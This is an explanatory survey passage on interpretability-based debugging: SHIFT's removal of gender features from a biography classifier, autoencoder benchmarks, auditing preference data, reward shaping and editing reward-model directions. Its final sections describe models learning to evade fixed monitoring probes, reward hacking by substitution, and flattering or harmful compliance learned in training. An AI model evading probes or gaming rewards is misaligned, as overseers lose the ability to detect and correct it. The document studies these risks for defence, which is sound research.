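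A classifier that sorts these biographies by gender gets every one right. The training labels contain no errors to correct, and adding more biographies of male professors and female nurses would not help. Biographies of female professors or male nurses would expose the fault, but the experiment assumes that no labeled ones are available. Marks and colleagues used such biographies only in the final test, where men and women were equally common in both professions.

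The selection step left 67 features. The researchers judged each one by the passages that activated it most in a large collection of general text, and by the tokens whose probability changed most when they switched it off. For example, they kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse", but rejected one that responded to female words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the logistic regression on the same biased biographies.

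As in FIND, the judges assessed features without a running score, and all the removals took effect together. But these judges were researchers rather than crowdworkers, and they saw more evidence about each feature than a word cloud provides. They had also built the biased dataset themselves. SHIFT only requires people to know what the classifier is for, so in principle they can discover a fault they did not expect, but the experiment did not test this.

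### Accuracy before and after the removal

The gender column in the table below shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, with "nurse" counted as female. Half the nurses in the test were men, so a classifier that ignores gender gets about 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on profession among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Pythia-70M | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
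|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data ("feature skyline") | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

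The first two columns together show where the classifier improved. A correct profession prediction also matches the person's gender for male professors and female nurses, whereas any prediction for female professors and male nurses matches either profession or gender, but not both. SHIFT therefore raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from 24.5% to 84.5%, while accuracy on the other two groups fell from 99.3% to 92.5%. Retraining raised these accuracies to 91.1% and 95.1%, respectively.

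After retraining, the classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on a balanced set of labeled biographies. SHIFT's advantage here was that it did not need that set.

Marks and colleagues also tried removing neurons. They had wanted people to judge the neurons in the same way as the autoencoder features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, a program used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with this unfair advantage, removing neurons worked much less well than removing autoencoder features, because the same neurons also helped to recognise the profession.

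The feature skyline chose autoencoder features in the same way. It matched the researchers' choices on overall accuracy but was less accurate on the worst-performing group, so it is not a true upper limit. It selected features for their effect on gender, regardless of how much they help predict the profession.

The keyword classifier compares each biography with 20 words chosen in advance, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "faculty", and predicts the profession using only the 20 similarity scores. This also corrects the model's features, but people choose what to keep instead of erasing gender. It takes very little work because nobody has to interpret anything inside the model.

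A later run of the experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model from Google. The researchers removed 43 of the 46 selected features. Without retraining, accuracy on profession rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, well short of the keyword classifier's 90.2%. Retraining raised it to 95.0%, again matching the accuracy from training on balanced data. The run also included the control that FIND's bias tests lacked, which was to remove the same number of randomly chosen features. This had almost no effect on either model, so the choice of features mattered.

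### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that this test was too easy. It repeats the Pythia experiment but removes only some of the 55 features. Ten of the 55 come from the autoencoder for the embeddings, where the model has not yet combined words with their context. The post also tries an alternative that needs no autoencoder, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a new classifier on the remaining text.

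| Pythia-70M | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 features removed, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier uses layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier uses layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

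The original classifier also used layer 4. At that layer, SHIFT with retraining beats deleting the gendered words by almost seven percentage points. But a classifier can use a different layer, and at layer 1 deleting the words does equally well. For a different language model, the post reports 92.7% accuracy from a classifier that used only the embeddings, again after deleting the gendered words.

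The results give no reason to prefer learned features to words on this task. They don't count against correcting features, because deleting a word from every text is itself feature-level feedback, applied to input features. SHIFT might still have an advantage if nobody suspected that the classifier used gender, since the feature descriptions would reveal it, although a list of the words with the most influence on the classifier probably would too.

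The importance of a few words may also explain why retraining worked so well here. Pronouns and titles carry most of the information about gender in the biographies, so a classifier retrained without the features for those words has few substitutes. In Enouen and Galhotra's experiments with bird photographs, by contrast, a model that could no longer use "forest" switched to "bamboo".

The post attributes the problem to the dataset rather than to SHIFT, and notes promising results on more complex data. It calls for tests in which the unwanted evidence cannot be found in particular words. One proposal is to improve a classifier that detects deception by a language model. Another is to check whether a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, favours flattery, and then remove the features responsible. *Sparse Feature Circuits* had already suggested work on reward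 models, but the post reports no known attempts.

Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise the group it concerns. They removed autoencoder features linked to stereotypes about race, gender and education from Gemma-2-9B. Removing features chosen by their effect on the output reduced stereotypes about which race or gender goes with which profession, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggests. Deleting every name would be a poor alternative, because the model would have no names from which to recognise a group. For bias about education, choosing features by correlation worked better, so SHIFT's way of selecting features is not always the best.

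### Replacing the human judge

If removing a few features repairs a classifier, the autoencoder must have separated the unwanted evidence from the rest. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use this to compare autoencoders with one another. Their score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after features are removed (ablated), and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended task without the bias. A score of 0 means that removing features did not improve accuracy, and 1 means that it raised accuracy to A_oracle. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia-70M, and the later run scores 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B.

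Having people judge features for every autoencoder would take far too long, so a program first ranks the features by

(d · P)(a₁ − a₀)

Here d is the feature's direction and P is the list of the classifier's weights, so d · P measures how much one unit of the feature moves the classifier's score. The feature's average values on texts with and without the concept are a₁ and a₀. Taking their difference eliminates features that are equally active in both kinds of text.

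A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then replaces the human judge. Given the five texts that activate a feature most and the five tokens that the feature promotes, it rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept. Karvonen and colleagues compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The researchers had revised the model's instructions after studying the disagreements, so agreement on new examples may be lower. The model also tended to miss real connections between features and concepts.

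A faster version, which uses no judge, trains a second classifier to predict the spurious trait, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to that classifier's predictions. Scores with and without the language model's judgments correlated at 0.81, so the fast version is a reasonable way to rank autoencoders.

Marks and colleagues wanted to show that people can remove a fault without any data that separates the right evidence from the wrong evidence. The fast version does not test this, because it needs labels for the trait it removes, and anyone who has labelled biographies of female professors and male nurses can train on them instead. A high score shows that the autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate features, but not that a person would have found the gender features or recognised them as a fault.

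The trait removed in this benchmark can be the relevant one. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the biased biographies relied mainly on profession, so they removed the profession features to make the classifier better at predicting gender. For professors and nurses, the best autoencoder raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%, while accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65%. This is a legitimate test of how well the autoencoder separates the two traits, but it does not repair the classifier. Which trait a classifier relied on also depended on training settings such as the number of texts processed at a time.

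Better autoencoders have improved results on this benchmark. In the original professor-and-nurse task on Pythia-70M, a single autoencoder of a newer type, called TopK, reached 90% accuracy on profession, while the older type reached 88% with autoencoders at all 16 places. TopK limits the number of active features directly instead of penalising their total activation.

### Autoencoders of different sizes

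People who remove a feature assume that it corresponds to something the model uses. One reason to doubt this is that the features depend on the size of the autoencoder. A small one may have a single feature for female words, while a larger one has separate features for "she", "mother" and women's first names, which researchers call feature splitting. Someone with time to judge only 20 features will then remove less of the evidence of gender with the larger autoencoder.

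Sparsity can also leave odd gaps in a feature. A text about a pig is also about a mammal, so an accurate description would activate two features. The sparsity penalty is smaller if the autoencoder learns one feature for pigs and another for all mammals except pigs. This problem is known as feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S may activate on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%. A person who looks only at the passages that activate a feature most cannot see which cases are missing.

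Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, measured the consequences with more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, usually removing 20 features at a time. For most types, the larger autoencoders were worse at removing spurious evidence. They were still worse when the researchers removed more features, so the limit of 20 does not explain the result. The researchers suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause, but they trained all sizes on the same amount of text, and larger autoencoders may need more.

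The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. It generally improved with size, and hierarchical designs like this one beat the others by 30 to 40% at removing spurious evidence and avoiding absorption. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that splitting depends on the design. However, the advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which may represent traits such as profession less clearly.

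### Activity that the features leave out

Marks and colleagues report that reconstruction error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activity, although they measured 17% in one place. Even a small share can greatly affect the model's predictions. In one layer, the autoencoder explained 96% of the variance, but replacing the real activity with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.58, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token to about 56% of what it was.

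SHIFT avoids this damage by keeping the error, but any false evidence in the error remains after the repair. The error seems to have contained little false evidence in the biographies, because predictions matched gender only 52% of the time after retraining. A subtler fault might be harder to capture. If the features in the two-neuron example miss 60% of a pattern, setting them to zero leaves that 60% in place.

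Larger autoencoders generally rebuild a model's internal activity more accurately, but most types also become worse at isolating a concept as they grow. Matryoshka autoencoders rebuild the activity slightly less accurately than the best alternatives but separate concepts better. Researchers have mostly judged new designs by how well they rebuild activity with few features. The *SAEBench* results suggest that this measure is a poor guide to which autoencoder would be most useful for debugging.

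### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even a good autoencoder may not be worth training. Each one for Pythia-70M took about two billion tokens of text to train, although others can reuse a published autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat autoencoders on several of their eight measures. They kept those measures to cover many aspects of quality, so their benchmark is better suited to choosing between autoencoders than to deciding whether to use one.

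Autoencoders did outperform the model's raw activity in one comparison, where a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single number. Features from every autoencoder gave much higher accuracy than the best neuron, which reached only 65% on Gemma-2-2B. This supports the claim that features are better units than neurons, but it is less relevant to debugging, where a classifier can use all the neurons at once and a person can edit the training texts.

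The keyword classifier and deleting pronouns are the more relevant baselines, and both did well on the biographies. But both required people to know beforehand which words were good or bad evidence. Autoencoder features would be most valuable for faults that nobody has thought of and that no list of words captures, and the biography experiments did not include such a fault.

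## Feature-level supervision in the training of language models

FIND and SHIFT repaired classifiers that had already learned a fault. More recent work uses feature-level feedback during training to influence what a chatbot learns. Developers often train chatbots on preference data, in which a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Each choice is prediction-level feedback that records which answer was preferred but not why, so a model trained on many thousands of choices can learn to produce bullet points, flattery or anything else the preferred answers had in common.

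### What preference training rewards

Many developers use the choices to train a reward model to give higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. They then train the language model to earn higher scores while staying close to its original behaviour. If π₀(y|x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the answer's reward, the ideal result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

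A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat an unwanted preference as a term that someone can subtract from the reward. If s(x, y) measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted feature, the corrected reward is

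r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain answer or an equally helpful one with emojis, and the emojis add 1 to the reward. With s at 1 for the emoji answer and 0 for the plain one, and β at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| λ | Reward advantage of emojis | Probability of the emoji answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
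| 2 | −1 | 0.12 |

At λ = 1, training does not change the model's use of emojis. A larger λ teaches the model to avoid them, even though nobody's choices favored avoiding them. This is feature-level feedback, and it has exactly these effects only if s measures only emojis.

### Finding out what people's choices reward

Someone has to discover an unwanted preference before correcting it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for such preferences in the data before any training takes place:

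1. They turn both answers into embeddings with a separate model from OpenAI and subtract one embedding from the other.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about four active features out of 32.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the two answers.
4. GPT-5-mini applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its answers do not match the feature's values well enough, the researchers drop the feature.
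5. A logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature affects people's choices between answers of equal length.

Across seven datasets, predictions from a short list of readable features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest of the improvement could still reflect a faulty preference that the features don't capture.

The most worrying results came from LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots. Refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs with the highest values, the researchers found correct refusals of toxic requests losing to answers that were often unsafe. In another collection, HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points, so developers who mix the two collections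 are training on contradictory preferences.

Some of the features may be spurious. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject seems an unlikely cause. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

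To correct the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest values for the refusal feature, then trained a reward model with three billion parameters on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

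The model learned the correction from ordinary labels, but the decision to make it was about a feature. At a minute per pair, a person would need almost 17 hours to reread 1,000 pairs. The experiment compared the corrected data only with the original data, not with labels from someone who had reread the pairs. Such a person might have kept some of the original choices, for example where a chatbot had refused a harmless request.

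The same correction changes chatbot rankings, because LMArena also uses its visitors' votes for a leaderboard. After the correction, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

Some preferences differ between people and need no correction. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of each annotator's conversations to adjust the weight of this one feature for that person, which slightly improved predictions of the person's remaining choices. This method lets a developer adapt a chatbot's formatting to its users without also adapting the politics of its answers.

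### Changing what a model learns from the data

Bhalla and colleagues go further and intervene in the training itself. They used Dolci, an open dataset for training chatbots, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal activity of the model they were about to train, Llama-3.1-8B. To avoid the feature splitting described earlier, they grouped features that tend to be active together. For every group of features and every group of similar answer pairs, they calculated

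Δ = (average of u inside the group of pairs) − (average of u outside it)

where u is positive if the features appear more in the chosen answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. If u averages −0.20 for refusals in pairs about weapons and −0.05 in all other pairs, Δ is −0.15, so the data discourage refusals about weapons in particular.

These differences predicted about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed during DPO. A version that sorted the data by prompt predicted 58%, probably because many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data. The analysis also revealed that parts of Dolci reward compliance with harmful requests, and the model refused such requests less often after training. Other parts reward flattering people who propose speculative physics theories.

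Researchers have developed several ways to stop a model from learning such things. One is concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which removes a concept's representation during training. The usual way to remove a direction v of length 1 from internal activity h is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). The model then has to fit the training data without using the concept. Bhalla and colleagues note that earlier studies of this and similar methods mostly used small, narrow datasets with planted faults. In their own, more realistic setting, they compared four alternatives:

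- Data filtering removes the words or examples that show the unwanted concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaves it out afterwards, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activity during training, so that the model has less reason to learn the concept itself.
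- Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score from the reward, as in the emoji example.

One experiment targeted one of five kinds of formatting at a time: bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal lines or dashes. A text search counted all five in the model's answers. Filtering out words and shaping the reward worked best overall and mostly preserved accuracy on general tests, but targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Some versions measured the unwanted concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A probe for one kind of formatting tended to respond to formatting in general. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more selective but removed less of the target, probably because of feature splitting.

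The experiments on harmful requests covered four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of these requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Activation steering worked poorly at first, and the trained models responded less to the steering direction. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to bypass the intervention. Steering worked better when they applied it to the rejected answers instead of the chosen ones.

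Narrower faults were harder to prevent. The researchers tried to stop the model from flattering amateur physicists, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising test questions and inventing links to sensitive resources. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. DPO made the model somewhat more likely to write questionable fan fiction, even after the researchers had filtered it out. An earlier stage of training had used many more such examples, and DPO may have strengthened what the model had already learned.

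Flattery in general was also common before DPO. Shaping the reward more strongly only returned flattery to about its level before DPO, and very strong shaping made the model less accurate. Subtracting a feature from the reward has little effect if both answers in most pairs show it equally.

### Rewarding a model with its own features

A feature can also provide the main reward rather than a correction to another reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as facts. Checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work, but a model's internal activity often indicates whether a claim is likely to be true.

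The system, built on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, uses one probe to find factual claims in an answer and another to estimate whether each claim is false. If a claim looks false, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward. The rest of the reward comes from the original Gemma model, which judges whether the text is readable and on topic.

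With the complete system, the model made 58% fewer hallucinations. Of that reduction, 35 percentage points came from the model writing more carefully after corrections were inserted partway through its answer, 13 from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model already made about 31% fewer hallucinations. The 58% figure therefore measures a system that checks and corrects its answers, and overstates what feature rewards taught the model.

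The 10-point improvement does not seem to come from the model saying less, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. Its results on ten standard tests were mostly unchanged. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost $344,000. But the monitoring missed 44% of the hallucinations, and the model dealt properly with only 58% of those the monitoring caught.

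### Who judges the features

People judged the features in the studies of FIND and SHIFT. In the newer work, another language model usually examines the evidence for each feature. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which builds sparse features into a reward model, uses GPT-4o to interpret them, on the grounds that there are too many to interpret by hand.

| | Judgements by another model | Judgements by people |
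|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | GPT-5 described the features and GPT-5-mini checked the descriptions | Three outside researchers rated 47 features; the research team chose which one to correct |
| Bhalla and colleagues | GPT-5-mini described groups of features | The research team browsed examples and chose what to change |
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which claims were false and which corrections were good | The research team audited the labels by hand |

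After GPT-5 describes a feature, someone still has to decide whether it should count. If a feature responds to refusals, for example, that person has to judge whether people's dislike of refusals is a fault. In the first two studies, the research teams made these decisions themselves. The three outside researchers rated all 47 features as interpretable and 41 as helpful, but their ratings do not show whether they would have agreed on which features to remove.

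Prasad and colleagues' system involves even less human judgement of features, because nobody inspected a feature and approved it as a sign of truth. The researchers trained the probes to predict Gemini's verdicts on individual claims, so any systematic error in those verdicts can pass into the reward. Because Gemini also graded the final results, the evaluation could miss such an error, although the manual audit provides some protection.

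A person who relies on a model's description may also miss what the description leaves out. Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples with a range of values. Reading the examples changed their interpretation of the sustainability feature.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

If a reward model has already learned a bias, someone can edit it directly. *HARVE* (2026) describes a method that starts from pairs in which one answer is good and the other exploits a known weakness of the reward model. It selects the pairs in which the exploiting answer scored higher, adds up the differences in internal activity between the two answers, and scales the total to a length of 1. The result is a direction v for that weakness. The method then edits the weights w of the layer that produces the reward:

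w′ = w − αPw

With a single direction, Pw is (w · v)v. If w is (2, 1), v is (1, 0) and α is 1, the new weights are (0, 1). An answer with activity (3, 4) now scores 4 instead of 10. Keeping the old weights and removing the direction from the activity, as in the earlier example, would also give 4. The edit needs no further training, but like FIND's mask, it discards any useful evidence in the same direction.

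*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this kind of removal on the tendency to agree with users. Each prompt contained a question and the user's suggested answer. The table shows how often reward models that had preferred the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it.

| Reward model and test | Before | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% |
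| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% | 17.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% | 88.7% |

Across five reward models and four tests, the rate fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations and rose significantly in one. The same edit improved AllenAI's model on general knowledge but made it worse at arithmetic problems, so edits need to be checked on more than one kind of question. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing editing methods also require someone to specify the bias in advance.

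### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A language model can still learn other ways to raise its score after one feature is removed from its reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a penalty on long answers. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred when they trained without the penalty. One explanation may be that expressing doubt takes extra words.

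The usual tests can miss this problem because they apply the corrected reward model to a fixed set of answers. The language model later learns to write different answers, which may exploit another weakness. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the fixed set can distinguish a real repair from a substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend training a language model with the corrected reward and measuring several features of its answers, along with their accuracy. By that standard, the improvements in reward models' test scores described above are incomplete evidence.

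A different kind of displacement can occur when training acts on a model's internal activity. The behaviour stays the same, but the model represents it in a form that the probe no longer detects. Suppose harmful answers produce the activity (2, 2), harmless ones produce (0, 0), and a probe calculates z = h₁ − 1, with positive values meaning harm. Training minimises

loss = max(0, 1 + z)

A harmful answer initially has a z of 1 and a loss of 2. If training lowers h₁ to 0 and leaves h₂ at 2, z becomes −1 and the loss falls to 0. But the rest of the model can still use h₂ to write the same harmful answer. A new probe trained on the changed activations would use h₂ to detect the harm.

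*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training language models against fixed probes reduced the loss to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probes after every training step greatly reduced harmfulness. In a separate experiment on honesty, training with updated probes raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. General abilities changed little in either experiment.

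New probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well in the trained models as in the original ones. This is evidence that training on internal features does not always ruin them for monitoring. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found something similar by training against one set of probes and testing with another. Probes kept their accuracy better after this training than after training against a classifier that judged the text.

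Even with updated probes, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One instead answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other answers were garbled. A probe for harm penalises harmful answers but does not show the model what to write instead. The models trained for honesty, by contrast, gave coherent answers. The models also withstood several standard attacks, but none specifically targeted the probes.

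Prasad and colleagues also used fixed probes, but they found no sign of evasion. The important difference is that their probes read the activity of an unchanged copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own internal activity. It could still have learned wording that produced misleading activity in the copy, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might lead to such evasion.

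Critics have called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that such training could plausibly help safety and that researchers need to study it to find out. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* also opposes an automatic ban, but treats hidden behaviour as a serious risk. A critic commenting on Nanda's post argues that interpretability tools should be held out to test whether a model is safe. Developers who train on some probes need to keep others out of training for the final test, just as they keep a test set separate from a development set.
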